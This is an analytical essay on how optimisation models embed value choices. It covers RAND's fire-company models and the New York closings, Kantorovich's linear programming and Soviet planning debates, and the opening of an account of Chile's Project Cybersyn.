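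Response time, by contrast, can be measured for every alarm, and the department can change it by moving a fire company. The RAND team knew it was a substitute. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, discussed using "internal" measures of performance as proxies for "global" ones. Thomson (2012), in *Fire Department Performance Management*, quotes a 1975 article in which the team presumed that shorter response times would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Swersey, who had worked on the fire project, later reported with Goldring and Geyer (1993), in *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, that attempts to measure the benefit of responding a minute faster had produced no valid, generalisable results.

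### The square-root law

Kolesar spent days working out the effects of each firehouse proposal separately and wondered why there was no general law. Edward Blum, who led the project, immediately gave him one. He said response distance falls with the square root of the number of companies because distance is the square root of area.

To see why, imagine n companies spaced evenly over a district of area A. Each covers a patch of area A/n. If a patch keeps its shape but has four times the area, every distance within it doubles. The average trip from a firehouse to an alarm is therefore

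distance = c × √(A/n)

where c depends on the street layout and on where the firehouses stand. Four times as many companies halve the trip, so each extra company helps less than the one before. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, confirmed the pattern with theoretical models, simulations and measurements.

A company that is already at a fire cannot answer another alarm, so n must count only the available companies. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* (Kolesar, 1975) estimates the number of busy companies by multiplying the alarm rate by the total working time per alarm. For example, if a district has four alarms an hour and each takes up two company-hours, eight companies are busy on average.

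Turning distance into time required a speed, and nobody in the department knew how fast its vehicles went. The team handed out stopwatches. The firefighters' union resisted at first, and some of the watches hit firehouse walls or mysteriously fell off trucks. Kolesar, Walker and Hausner (1975), in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, fitted the results to a simple physical model. On a short trip the driver speeds up for half the way and slows down for the rest, so time grows with the square root of distance. On a longer trip the vehicle reaches a cruising speed, and each further mile adds the same amount of time. Thomas (1977), in *Applications of Fire Protection Models in Urban Planning*, gives average values from several cities:

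minutes = 2.10 × √miles, for trips up to 0.38 miles

minutes = 0.65 + 1.70 × miles, for longer trips

By RAND's formula, a one-mile trip takes 2.35 minutes and a two-mile trip takes 4.05 minutes. ISO, the American insurance-rating body, still uses the formula, according to MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*.

The project's fiercest critics are the urban epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an extract from their 1998 book, they object that eleven of the fifteen units RAND timed worked in Lower Manhattan, and that none was an engine. Wolfe answers that engines had no odometers that read tenths of a mile, and that the department spared its most overworked companies the extra paperwork. His answer explains the gap in the sample, but the data are still missing. Later checks do support the formula. In New Haven, for instance,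 Swersey and colleagues compared its predictions with 50 actual fires and found close agreement on average, though this is only indirect evidence about a Bronx company on its tenth run of the night.

### Two districts and twenty companies

Even a perfect formula for travel time does not determine where fire companies should go. Suppose a city has 20 companies and two districts. District D is dense, covering 4 square miles with 32 alarms a day. District S is suburban, covering 16 square miles with 2 alarms a day. For simplicity, assume that every company is available and that travel time in minutes is √(A/n), where A is the district's area in square miles and n is the number of companies there.

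One possible goal is the shortest average time per alarm. The total for all the day's alarms is

32 × √(4/D) + 2 × √(16/S) = 64/√D + 8/√S

where D and S now stand for the number of companies in each district. At the best split, shifting a little capacity from one district to the other gains nothing, which happens when 32/D^1.5 equals 4/S^1.5. D must then have four times as many companies as S, so it gets 16 and S gets 4. The other goal is equal times. That requires 4/D to equal 16/S, so D gets 4 companies and S gets 16.

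| Companies in D and S | Minutes in D | Minutes in S | Average per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.67 |
| 4 and 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first goal, a household in S waits four times as long for help as one in D, though it may pay the same taxes. Under the second, everyone waits a minute, but that is twice as long as before for D, which has sixteen times as many alarms. Both goals use response time as the measure of success, so choosing that proxy doesn't settle the value choice between them.

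The proxy also obscures a question of fact, because neither calculation includes how much damage a minute's delay does in each place. If a minute's delay did eight times as much damage in S, perhaps because S is full of timber yards, the split with the least total damage would be 10 and 10. If it did more damage in D, because its tenements are crowded and burn quickly, D should have even more than 16. A planner who minimises travel time without knowing these figures in effect assumes that a minute's delay does the same damage everywhere.

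### Rider's adjustable goal

Kenneth Rider, another member of the team, built a model that lets officials vary a trade-off parameter, so its designers did not have to settle on a goal in advance. The model is presented in *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies in New York City* (Rider, 1976). As Thomas describes it, a setting of 0 equalises average travel times across regions, and 1 minimises the average time per alarm. Values in between give compromises, while values above 1 equalise the companies' workloads. The computer calculates travel times and workloads for each allocation, and managers decide which they prefer.

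A simplified rule, which is not Rider's own formula, shows how one number can do this. Give each district companies in proportion to

area × (alarms per square mile)^(2p/3)

In the invented city, p = 0 equalizes response times by placing 4 companies in D and 16 in S, and p = 1 gives the lowest average time with 16 in D and 4 in S. At p = 0.5, each district gets 10. At p = 1.5, companies are allocated in proportion to alarms, with about 19 in D and one in S. Crews then have roughly equal workloads, but an alarm in S waits four minutes, so firefighters have an interest in choosing this setting and residents of S have an interest in avoiding it.

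Rider found that one value of his parameter closely reproduced New York's existing allocation, but the department may not have been making that trade-off. The 10 and 10 split could come either from a compromise between efficiency and equality or from a belief that delay does eight times as much damage in S. No one can tell from the allocation alone which of these its makers had in mind, or whether they had thought about either.

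The model made one value choice easy to see and adjust, but it used travel time as the measure throughout. Rider's *Introduction to a method for the allocation of fire companies* described the method as a compromise between equal coverage and minimising "total citywide fire risk". In the 1976 article, the second goal is to minimise travel time, which is the same as minimising fire risk only if travel time is a good proxy for it.

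### Which companies closed

The city closed its first companies before Rider's model was published. Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues (1975), in *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, report that in November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. They credit these changes and adaptive response with saving more than $5 million a year, reducing workloads and distributing companies more equitably. As the city's finances worsened, the mayor's office asked for more closings. According to Green and Kolesar, by 1978 the department had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies.

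RAND sorted districts into seven hazard classes, ranging from valuable commercial property to one- and two-storey wooden houses. It then looked for regions with faster responses than others in their class, where the city could close a company and still leave the region no worse off than its peers. From 1975 the department also used a second model to choose which firehouse to close. Wallace and Wallace explain that it picked the one whose removal left the lowest average travel time. The procedure therefore aimed for equal response times among regions of the same class and for efficiency within each region.

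The hazard classes were meant to reflect that a minute's delay matters more in some buildings than in others. Wallace and Wallace argue that the classes were too broad to do so. One class included East Flatbush in Brooklyn, Astoria in Queens and Riverdale in the Bronx, which had different housing, population densities and special hazards. Their more basic objection is that fire companies were densest, for good reason, where fires were most frequent, so a rule that selects areas with unusually fast responses will select the areas with the most fires.

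Thomson makes the same point with maps. When a fire department grows, it puts companies where the fires are, and response times there fall. When it has to shrink, those short response times make the same places look overprotected. She calculates that 27 of the 35 cuts in the 1970s fell in the areas with the greatest need, and finds the same pattern in closings the city made or proposed in 2003 and 2011. The fire officers' union, which has a stake in keeping companies open, hosts her article on its website.

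Her maps show who bore the cuts, but not that the city had chosen the wrong goal. Suppose the invented city has 16 companies in D and 4 in S, and must close four. Under an equal-times rule, all four would come from D, while minimising the average would take three from D and one from S. Even a planner who cared only about reaching the most alarms quickly would make most of the cuts in D, the busy district, because it has most of the companies and each extra one there saves little time.

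The time of day matters more. If all 16 companies in D are free, closing four raises the average trip from 30 seconds to about 35. If eight are out at other alarms, closing four raises it from 42 seconds to 60. The second case is realistic, since RAND reported that about half the Bronx companies were typically busy at eight o'clock on a summer evening. RAND's models allowed for busy companies, but Wallace and Wallace complain that they used average and average-peak availability, never the worst level on record.

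Averages over a whole city can mislead in a similar way. In New Haven, Swersey and colleagues found that closing one engine company would add less than five seconds to the average trip citywide. They called that figure misleading because trips in the area around the closed firehouse would take about 45 seconds longer. Thomson found that responses to serious fires in New York averaged about four minutes between 2002 and 2010, but 46 per cent took longer. The national standard she cites allows 10 per cent to do so.

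### Who decided

In Wolfe's summary of *The Fires*, Joe Flood accuses John O'Hagan, the fire chief and later commissioner, of using faulty RAND studies and the closings to take fire protection away from poor neighbourhoods, so as to please politicians and the property industry and punish his enemies. Wolfe, who is O'Hagan's daughter, replies that RAND supplied tools and "was not in the room" when officials made the decisions, and that Flood cites no internal memo from the fire department or the budget office showing how they made them.

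Some of her corrections weaken Flood's case. He describes twelve companies as closed, but she counts seven that the department disbanded and five that it redeployed in the same borough. One of the five reappeared under a new name at the same address, but another moved more than a mile, so its old neighbours did lose cover. She also points out that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977. That period includes the expansion of the late 1960s, so the total is weak evidence about the cuts that followed.

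The analysts also describe their role as limited. Kolesar wrote in 1975 that the recent changes were "based partially" on his analysis, and Green and Kolesar acknowledge that other considerations, "some overtly political", influenced the later closings. But Wallace and Wallace say that one RAND model was the sole basis for the cuts of 1972 and 1974. The two sides may be describing different decisions. Officials can use a model to identify which district looks overprotected and still decide for themselves how many companies to close, whether to follow the ranking, and what to offer in compensation. In 1974 the department kept six firefighters rather than five in each of 32 companies in poor areas, and assigned extra squads to places that had lost a company.

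Wallace and Wallace also see a wider plan to let poor districts decline. They cite a January 1970 memo by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon. Using alarm figures from the institute, Moynihan called fires a "leading indicator" of social pathology and suggested that race might benefit from a period of "benign neglect". He used alarms as a proxy for misconduct, and they were a bad one. New York's 239,318 alarms in 1969 included 72,060 false alarms and 41,039 emergencies other than fires. Only 47,492 were fires in buildings, and many of those were accidents. The memo is evidence of how a White House adviser viewed people in poor districts, but it does not show why New York closed particular fire companies nearly three years later.

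Firefighters' unions and residents challenged the closings in court, alleging racial motives. In *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972) and *Towns v. Beame* (1974), federal judges refused to halt the closings while the cases continued. Green and Kolesar say the strength of the analysis helped defeat the lawsuits. Wolfe, who examined the files, gives a more exact account in which the plaintiffs could still have tried to prove their claims, but both cases became inactive after a few months and ended by agreement, in 1974 and 1976. No court finally decided whether race had motivated the closings, and the judges were not asked to decide whether the closings had caused more fires.

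### Did the closings spread the fires?

Wallace and Wallace argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of fires and abandonment. A fire that burns too long empties a building, the owner abandons it, and the empty shell attracts more fires and drives the neighbours away, so the destruction spreads from block to block. On this account, a few minutes' delay could do far more harm than the damage to the first building suggests, and a model that treats each alarm separately would leave out most of that harm.

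The rise in fires started before the closings. Alarms nearly doubled between 1963 and 1968, and the department added companies in the last two of those years. The closings cannot have begun the rise, though they may have worsened or prolonged it. Wolfe gives these figures for fires in buildings:

| Year | New York City | Bronx |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 47,492 | 10,937 |
| 1975 | 54,957 | 13,738 |
| 1976 | 56,810 | 13,996 |
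| 1977 | 50,941 | 12,120 |
| 1978 | 44,670 | 10,054 |

From 1969 to 1976, building fires rose by 20 per cent in the city and by 28 per cent in the Bronx. The Bronx lost about 300,000 residents during the 1970s, so the risk to those who stayed rose faster than the number of fires. By 1978 both the city and the Bronx had fewer building fires than in 1969, even though 24 company locations had closed. This counts against the view that the closings were the main cause, but it doesn't refute it, because a district that has lost many of its buildings has fewer left to burn. The department changed its statistical categories in 1977, so the last two rows are less comparable with the others.

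The death figures seem to support the defenders' case. Deaths peaked at 310 in 1970, when the department had the most firefighters, and fell to 245 in 1975. Wolfe reports 289 deaths in 1976, fewer than the 340 the Wallaces had projected. She also cites a study that found fewer deaths per building fire in 1972–78 than in 1958–71. But this ratio is a poor test of the epidemic theory. If slow responses let fires spread to more buildings, the number of fires rises, and deaths per fire can fall while more people lose their homes.

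Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980) opened *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* by complaining that the Wallaces had repeated the same allegations for more than three years. They added that the paper under discussion barely mentioned New York. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, still described the project as having had a high impact. A model can have a high impact in this sense because officials act on it, regardless of what happens to the people affected.

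A convincing test would compare districts that lost fire companies with districts that had similar buildings, incomes and fire trends but kept theirs. This is difficult because the city made its cuts where companies were dense, which was also where fires had been increasing. More fires after a closing might therefore be a continuation of the earlier trend. Citywide totals and maps of the closings cannot separate that trend from the effect of the closings. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that the city reduced protection in some of its most dangerous districts without knowing how much harm slower responses would cause. It does not establish that using the models caused the burning of the Bronx, where poverty, abandonment and the flight of residents were already under way.

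### Did response time predict losses?

Wallace and Wallace describe an undated memo from 1972 or 1973 in which Edward Ignall, a member of the project's staff, asked what a minute of response time is worth. He proposed comparing property damage with response distance in the fire records for 1968 and 1969, then checking the result against the next two years. He noted that the records gave distances rather than times and did not reliably show how far a fire had spread when the first company arrived. Fires also differed in how late they were discovered and how fast they grew. The memo suggests that the team had not properly tested its assumption about response time when the closings began. The Wallaces treat it as proof that the staff knew their work was unethical, but a proposal to test an assumption is weak evidence of bad faith.

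RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) reported the results for 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. RAND counted a fire as serious if it had destroyed more than 15 per cent of the building's contents. An estimated 3 to 7 per cent of fires were already serious when the department sent out its first company. The share that were serious on arrival rose with distance in nine of the ten cases examined. In wooden and other non-fireproof buildings, it typically rose by about 5 per cent for each extra mile.

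The five percent increase is probably proportional rather than five percentage points, since RAND used percentages that way elsewhere in the same summary. In that case, if 50 of every 1,000 fires would otherwise be serious when crews arrive, an extra mile raises the number to 52 or 53. Response distance therefore predicted losses only weakly, and RAND published the finding almost five years after the first closings. The study measured only the state of a fire on arrival. It did not estimate deaths or the damage done while crews found the flames and got water onto them. Wallace and Wallace estimate that this took two to ten minutes after the company reached the alarm box.

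A weak average effect may justify preferring a shorter trip to a longer one when everything else is equal. To choose between districts, the planner also has to know how much worse a delay is in a crowded tenement than in a detached house. Even the value of a second engine was largely guesswork. Swersey and colleagues knew of only one attempt to weigh the first engine's arrival against the second's, and it gave the first twice the weight based on interviews with a single New York fire officer.

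## Who chooses the goal when a whole economy is optimised?

Soviet mathematical economists had a harder problem than New York's analysts, who knew the purpose of a fire department. The economists hoped to optimise an entire economy. Steel used for tractors cannot also be used for saucepans, so their objective function had to rank nearly everything the country made. Their method came from a single industry, where the state had already done the ranking.

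### From plywood to the national plan

In the late 1930s the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust asked mathematicians at Leningrad State University how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines, each of which peeled each kind at a different speed. Leonid Kantorovich's solution was the beginning of linear programming, eight years before Dantzig's simplex method. *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich 1960), the English translation of his 1939 report, explains the idea with a simpler case.

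A factory makes an item from two parts on seven machines. If each machine splits its day so that it makes equal numbers of both parts, the factory finishes 77 items a day. Kantorovich compared how many second parts each machine could make in the time it takes to make one first part. A turret lathe could make one and a half, a milling machine two, and an automatic lathe about 2.7. The turret lathes should therefore make only first parts and the automatic lathe only second parts, while the milling machines make enough of each to equalise the totals. Output rises to 86 items a day with no new equipment.

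The plywood problem was too big to solve by inspection, and standard methods would have needed about a billion trials. Kantorovich gave each product a number, which he called a resolving multiplier, and assigned each machine to the product for which its output times the multiplier was highest. He then adjusted the multipliers until the products came out in the right proportions. The calculation took five or six hours, and the resulting assignment raised the Trust's output by 5 per cent over the simplest arrangement.

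The proportions were given in advance, for example 10 per cent of the first kind of wood and 36 per cent of the fourth. Kantorovich wrote that Soviet enterprises had to keep to the mix set by the state, whereas a capitalist would make whatever brought the most profit. He also described a version with no fixed mix that maximises az + by, where z and y are the numbers of two items and a and b are their values in roubles. In that version, prices determine how much each item counts towards the total, and the Soviet state set most prices too.

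In his 1939 report, Kantorovich already applied the method beyond the factory, to dividing orders among enterprises, land among crops and freight among railway routes. He argued that even a gain of a tenth of a per cent across most of the economy would be worth a great deal. During the war he extended the idea to the national plan, proposing that officials calculate multipliers for the whole economy and use them as prices, so that managers could tell from their factory's accounts which way of working served the plan.

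Gardner (1990) recalls that Stalin had purged the economists years before he purged the party, and that anyone who said the planned economy could cut a lot of waste was taking a great personal risk. The 1939 paper did not circulate widely. After Stalin's death, Kantorovich campaigned openly for his methods against orthodox economists. Boldyrev and Düppe describe his role as that of a "partisan technocrat" in *Programming the USSR*.

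### Prices that change with the goal

Economists now call such multipliers shadow prices. A shadow price is how much the best achievable score would rise with one more unit of a scarce resource. Take an invented economy that makes x hospital beds and y bicycles. A bed takes one hour of labour and two units of steel, and a bicycle takes two hours and one unit. With 100 hours and 80 units of steel available, the limits are

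x + 2y ≤ 100 (labour)

2x + y ≤ 80 (steel)

If each bed and each bicycle counts for one point, the best plan is 20 beds and 40 bicycles, which uses up both resources and scores 60. With one more hour of labour, the economy could make two-thirds of a bicycle more and a third of a bed less. This would raise the score by 1/3, which is the shadow price of labour.

Suppose the health ministry wins an argument and each bed now counts 3. The best plan is then 40 beds and no bicycles, which scores 120, compared with 100 for the old plan. It uses all the steel but leaves 60 hours of labour unused, so an extra hour of labour is worth nothing.

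| Goal | Beds | Bicycles | Value of one more hour | Value of one more unit of steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bed counts 1 | 20 | 40 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A bed counts 1.5 | 20 | 40 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| A bed counts 3 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| As many as possible, in equal numbers | 26.7 | 26.7 | 0 | 1/3 of a pair |

The first two rows have the same plan but different prices, which would affect factories' decisions. Suppose an engineer finds a way to save three hours of labour by using one more unit of steel. At the first row's prices, the labour saved is worth 1 and the extra steel costs 1/3, so the factory should accept the change. At the second row's prices, the labour is worth 1/2 and the steel costs 2/3, so the factory should refuse it.

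In his later work Kantorovich called these prices "objectively determined valuations". They are objective in that anyone who starts from the same goal and data will arrive at the same prices. But if a planner changes the weight the goal gives to hospital beds, the price of steel changes in every factory, even though the steel itself is the same.

### The search for a single criterion

In 1963 the Soviet Academy of Sciences founded the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, under the economist Nikolai Fedorenko. The institute was home to the System for Optimal Functioning of the Economy (SOFE), which *The Growth and Marcescence of the "System for Optimal Functioning of the Economy"* (Ericson, 2019) describes as perhaps the most systematic attempt to bring mathematical methods into Soviet planning. *On the Elaboration of a System of Optimal Functioning*, a Soviet text on the programme,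 called for optimal decisions at every level, from the enterprise up to Gosplan, the state planning committee. That raised the question of what these decisions should optimise, and in the 1960s and 1970s economists argued over a single "optimality criterion" for the whole country.

Kantorovich proposed maximising the number of complete sets of final goods, in fixed proportions. Viktor Novozhilov, an economist in Leningrad, preferred minimising the labour needed to produce a given list of goods. Under both criteria, someone has to write the list. The planner's values then enter as a constraint, while the objective function appears to concern only efficiency.

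Another candidate was national income or total consumption. But adding up bread, coats and flats requires prices, and the reformers wanted to replace the official ones. Some of the institute's economists therefore proposed measuring consumers' satisfaction, which they would estimate from what households bought. This came closest to letting the public choose, though Soviet purchases also reflected people's incomes and what the shops had in stock. Every candidate also required a decision about how much consumption to give up now for more in ten years' time, which mattered a great deal because the Soviet Union invested so heavily.

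The main resistance came from political economists, who taught and developed the official Marxist theory. *Discourse on market in the Soviet political economy* (Ananyin and Melnik, 2025) distinguishes the political economists' schools at the Academy's Institute of Economics and at Moscow State University from the mathematical school at Fedorenko's institute. Marxist theory derives value from labour, so it was hard to reconcile with a method that can price labour at zero and steel at 1.5. Some Marxists also feared that the formulas would turn Soviet economics into Western economics, according to LittleSis' short profile *Central Economic Mathematical Institute*. The party leadership also had a practical reason for caution. A published criterion would have shown how much meat or housing a tank was worth, and anyone could have compared that number with the budget.

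A better objection is that a country may have no single ranking to discover. The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can always combine people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent social ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as not always following one person's ranking. Governments can still adopt a criterion, but they have to impose part of it rather than derive it all from people's rankings.

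In *Talous ja politiikka sosialismissa*, the Finnish economist Sutela distinguishes Soviet proposals to rationalise socialism, which would guide the economy by fixed criteria, from proposals to reform it into a field of independent activities. Only rationalisation requires everyone to work towards one goal. Orekhovsky (2021) suggests that the mathematicians and their Marxist opponents had more in common than they admitted, since both believed economists could work out correct prices objectively. He argues that this belief helped keep prices under state control until 1991.

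Gosplan never adopted a single criterion for the whole economy. Linear programming could still work within an industry, as it did for the Plywood Trust, which got 5 per cent more output in the required mix. Everyone there had accepted that more output in that mix was better.

### Glushkov's network

Optimising the economy also meant collecting figures from many thousands of enterprises. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed linking computers at large factories and government agencies, but Khrushchev never backed it, according to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), a blog post on the Soviet networks. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, designed a far larger system, OGAS (All-State Automated System). It was to have a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 terminals.

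OGAS would have left the choice of goal with the state. In CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the media historian Benjamin Peters explains that state plans, not market prices, would still have determined economic decisions, and computer models would have sped those decisions up. Glushkov pictured the state as the brain and the network as a nervous system for the nation's industry. The designers of Chile's Cybersyn also pictured their network as a nervous system.

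By 1964 the proposal had reached the top of the party. e-flux's *The Great Accelerator* recounts that Glushkov estimated it would cost more than the space and atomic programmes combined. In 1965 the leadership chose a rival reform by the economist Yevsey Liberman, who promised that his would cost only the paper it was printed on. Glushkov tried again on 1 October 1970, before the Politburo, the party's highest committee. The finance minister opposed him, and the leadership settled for separate computer systems in ministries and factories, without the national network meant to join them.

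Historians disagree about why the reform failed. Slava Gerovitch, in Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), emphasises officials who saw computerised decisions as a threat to their power and obstructed the reform with reviews and reorganisations. He also describes how few resources the reformers had. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute got its first computer only in 1967, and had to install the slow, unreliable machine in a local high school. When its economists asked the Defence Ministry to share the network it was building, the ministry answered that it received all the money it asked for while they received nothing, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money". The institute dropped the information system and turned to what Gerovitch calls "optimization on paper".

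Peters also blames the bureaucracy, but he thinks it had too little hierarchy. In an interview with Gershon, he rejects censorship and technological backwardness as explanations for the failure and says ministries competed freely to pursue their own interests. The state could not make them cooperate, whereas American researchers built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, with public money and considerable collaboration. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, he told Hutchings that the failure was not inevitable.

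In Gerovitch's account, officials unite against a reform, while in Peters's they fight one another over it. An archival study, *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR* (2022), is closer to Peters. It concludes that the bureaucracy did not oppose computerised planning as such. Participants each tried to lead the project and interpret it to their own advantage, and the result was a system for Gosplan's own calculations. But the study gives more weight than Peters does to technical problems, including weak hardware and software and the difficulty of turning planning into algorithms. The machine in the high school supports that view, though a government that wanted the network badly enough could have bought the institute a better one.

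Peters's account also helps explain why it was so hard to agree on a single criterion. He calls the Soviet administration a "heterarchy", in which every office answers to several competing standards of value. Adopting a national objective function would have meant overruling those standards, and neither Glushkov nor the institute had the authority to do that. Gerovitch writes that the cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

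### Reports from people with targets to meet

A bigger network would also have carried false figures. In 1939 Kantorovich answered critics who doubted that the necessary data existed. He wrote that any normal enterprise already had output norms for its machines, because it needed them to calculate wages and write reports. But those uses gave people a reason to distort the numbers. A manager who admitted that a machine could do more might get a higher target the next year, and the workers might earn less for the same effort.

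Kantorovich argued that errors in the data would average out. One large egg may be rotten, he observed, but the 500 largest eggs out of 1,000 will almost certainly be a good choice. This is true of random errors, but not when everyone errs in the same direction, as managers do if they all hide capacity.

Suppose the steelworks in the invented economy can supply 100 units but reports 80. If beds and bicycles count equally, the true optimum is about 33 of each, which scores 66.7. The computer's plan is 20 beds and 40 bicycles, which scores 60. This plan loses a tenth of the possible output, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the loss because the plan is optimal for the figures supplied.

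Officials and managers also met their targets in ways that defeated the purpose. Kantorovich complained that many enterprises fulfilled the plan in tons or roubles but missed the required mix, which left surpluses of some goods and shortages of others. In 1959 Khrushchev complained that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because their plans were measured in weight. A better proxy than weight would have helped with the chandeliers, but not with the false reporting in Uzbekistan, where officials in the late 1970s and early 1980s claimed millions of tons of cotton that nobody had grown.

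### Could a computer replace the market?

The argument over whether planners could calculate at all is older than computers. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, traces it to the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued that common ownership of factories and machines would abolish the market that sets their prices. Without those prices, planners could not rationally compare one way of producing something with another. A new railway, for example, would save labour and fuel but use up iron and machinery, and planners would have no common unit for comparing the two.

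Kantorovich's multipliers answer that argument well by pricing iron and labour without anyone trading them. But calculating them requires someone to value the final goods first. In a market, those values depend on what people are willing to pay, so someone with ten times the income has far more influence. Relying on willingness to pay is also a value choice, though no official has to make it, and people who disagree about beds and bicycles can each buy what they want without first agreeing on a national ratio.

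The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought planners could find prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. He later took up cybernetics, and Michał Krzykawski's chapter in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, edited by Hui (2024), describes Lange's attempt to base state planning on it. Near the end of his life, Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

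Friedrich Hayek's objection would apply however quickly the sums could be done. He argued that the knowledge planners need never exists as a complete table that someone could send to Moscow. It is scattered among people who know their own machines, suppliers and customers, it changes as they work, and much of it is hard to put into words. The steelworks manager may be honest and still not know what the plant could produce, because nobody has yet had a reason to try a different furnace lining.

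Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell answered both men in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They proposed detailed planning in physical units, with computers balancing the output of each industry against the needs of the others. Most products use only a few others directly, so most coefficients in the equations are zero and a computer can solve them step by step. They would also keep a market in consumer goods and expand production of whatever sold for more than its labour cost. The public's purchases would then set the weights for beds and bicycles, which answers the calculation argument well. The proposal explains much less well how planners would learn about products and methods that nobody has tried, or why managers would report truthfully.

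### A planner that won every time

Fernández Salguero analyses a computer simulation that puts a planner and two kinds of market into the same invented economies. Each economy has 150 sectors, 140 firms and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner sees demand only roughly and then solves

x = Ax + d

where d is the final demand for each product, A lists how much of each product goes into making a unit of every other, and x is the total that each sector must produce. In the ordinary market, firms and prices adjust over ten rounds. A second version, the "meta-market", has smoother prices and larger buffers against shortage. A separate program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, rights violations and environmental damage, and adds them up using 25 random sets of weights.

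| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five test economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy under every set of weights. A search for shocks that would make the planner lose, such as corruption or transport breakdowns, found none.

Fernández Salguero concludes that this does not show planning to be better, because the simulation favours the planner in several ways. In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firms, and none could enter however high the price rose. The planner had access to the production table A, while the firms neither used it nor bought materials from one another. The planner also had a rule to supply at least 94 per cent of the demand for essential goods when capacity allowed, and the scoring program penalised shortages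 of those goods, among other things. A market with emergency reserves or rationing might have done much better at avoiding such shortages.

The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so no set of weights could penalise the planner for violating rights. Winning under every set of weights is therefore weak evidence, as it was when the two-programme example left out the poor group.

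The scoring contains further value choices. Someone labelled at least eighteen sectors essential and decided how large a loss of quality equals a given loss from corruption. Fernández Salguero finds no empirical basis for the scales used in that comparison. Because the scoring adds everything together, enough extra output can make up for violated rights, so he suggests treating rights as constraints instead.

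The simulation solved the basic equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, and Fernández Salguero concludes that computation is not the binding constraint. A real national plan would include many more products and need constant revision, but size alone is no longer a convincing objection to such a plan.

In one test of honest reporting, 1,500 participants exaggerated their needs by between 15 and 140 per cent. Penalties made lying unprofitable on average, and an audit caught 91 per cent of the exaggerations. But the audit relied on an independent signal that was close to each participant's true need and that nobody could corrupt. Soviet planners had no such signal for Uzbek cotton, and a faster computer would not have given them one.

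More computing power would make it easier to see which results depend on the goal. Fernández Salguero recommends mapping which weights favour which system, and he considers this manageable even with eleven kinds of loss. The map is simple for the economy of beds and bicycles, where the plan of 20 beds and 40 bicycles is best whenever a bed counts for between half and twice as much as a bicycle. Members of a parliament could debate whether a hospital bed is worth more than two bicycles without knowing linear programming.

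## Can a government build chosen political values into a computer system?

Soviet economists argued for years over what their computers should maximise, whereas in Chile President Salvador Allende told a system's designer which political values he wanted in it. On 12 November 1971, the British management consultant Stafford Beer went to the presidential palace in Santiago to explain his plan for managing the country's nationalised industry. By Beer's account, Allende insisted that the system be decentralised, anti-bureaucratic and open to workers' participation. The plan became Project Cybersyn, named after "cybernetics" and "synergy", which the team worked on until the military coup of September 1973. The project's letters and telexes show what happened to Allende's values once engineers had to put them into practice.

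### A nervous system for industry

Allende, a socialist who had won the 1970 election by 1.3 per cent of the vote, wanted to nationalise major industries while keeping Chile's constitution and civil liberties. By the end of 1971 the state controlled more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the twenty largest companies. It replaced their managers with its own appointees, called interventors. Eden Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) describes how the governing parties shared out these posts evenly, regardless of how much talent each party had. Some workers refused to listen to an interventor from a rival party.

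Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with a senior post at CORFO, the state development corporation, asked for help from Beer, who was known for applying cybernetics to companies. Beer's Viable System Model, based on the human nervous system, has five levels. In a Chilean firm, the plants would form the first level. The second would carry figures from each plant to the others and to an operations director at the third. These three levels would handle daily production. The fourth level, which planned ahead, and the fifth, which set the firm's direction, would step in only when the lower levels failed to solve a serious problem.

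Beer believed that the same structure described a cell, a company and a state. When he explained the model to Allende and reached the top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said that this, at last, was "el pueblo", the people. If the president stands for the people, an order from the palace counts as self-government, and nothing in the model would reveal that the people disagreed. Allende had told an interviewer that he favoured a centralised economy in which enterprises carried out the government's production plans. His commitments to the people and to central control were therefore in tension, and Beer hoped to find the right balance between them.

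### Four components

| Component | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Link nationalised firms to a central computer by telex | Carried daily figures and, during a strike, urgent messages |
| Cyberstride | Give early warning of unusual changes in factory figures | Worked, but reported days late |
| CHECO | Simulate the economy so that officials could test policies | Never got beyond experiments |
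| Operations room | Show the results to decision-makers | A prototype stood ready at the end of 1972, but never went into regular use |

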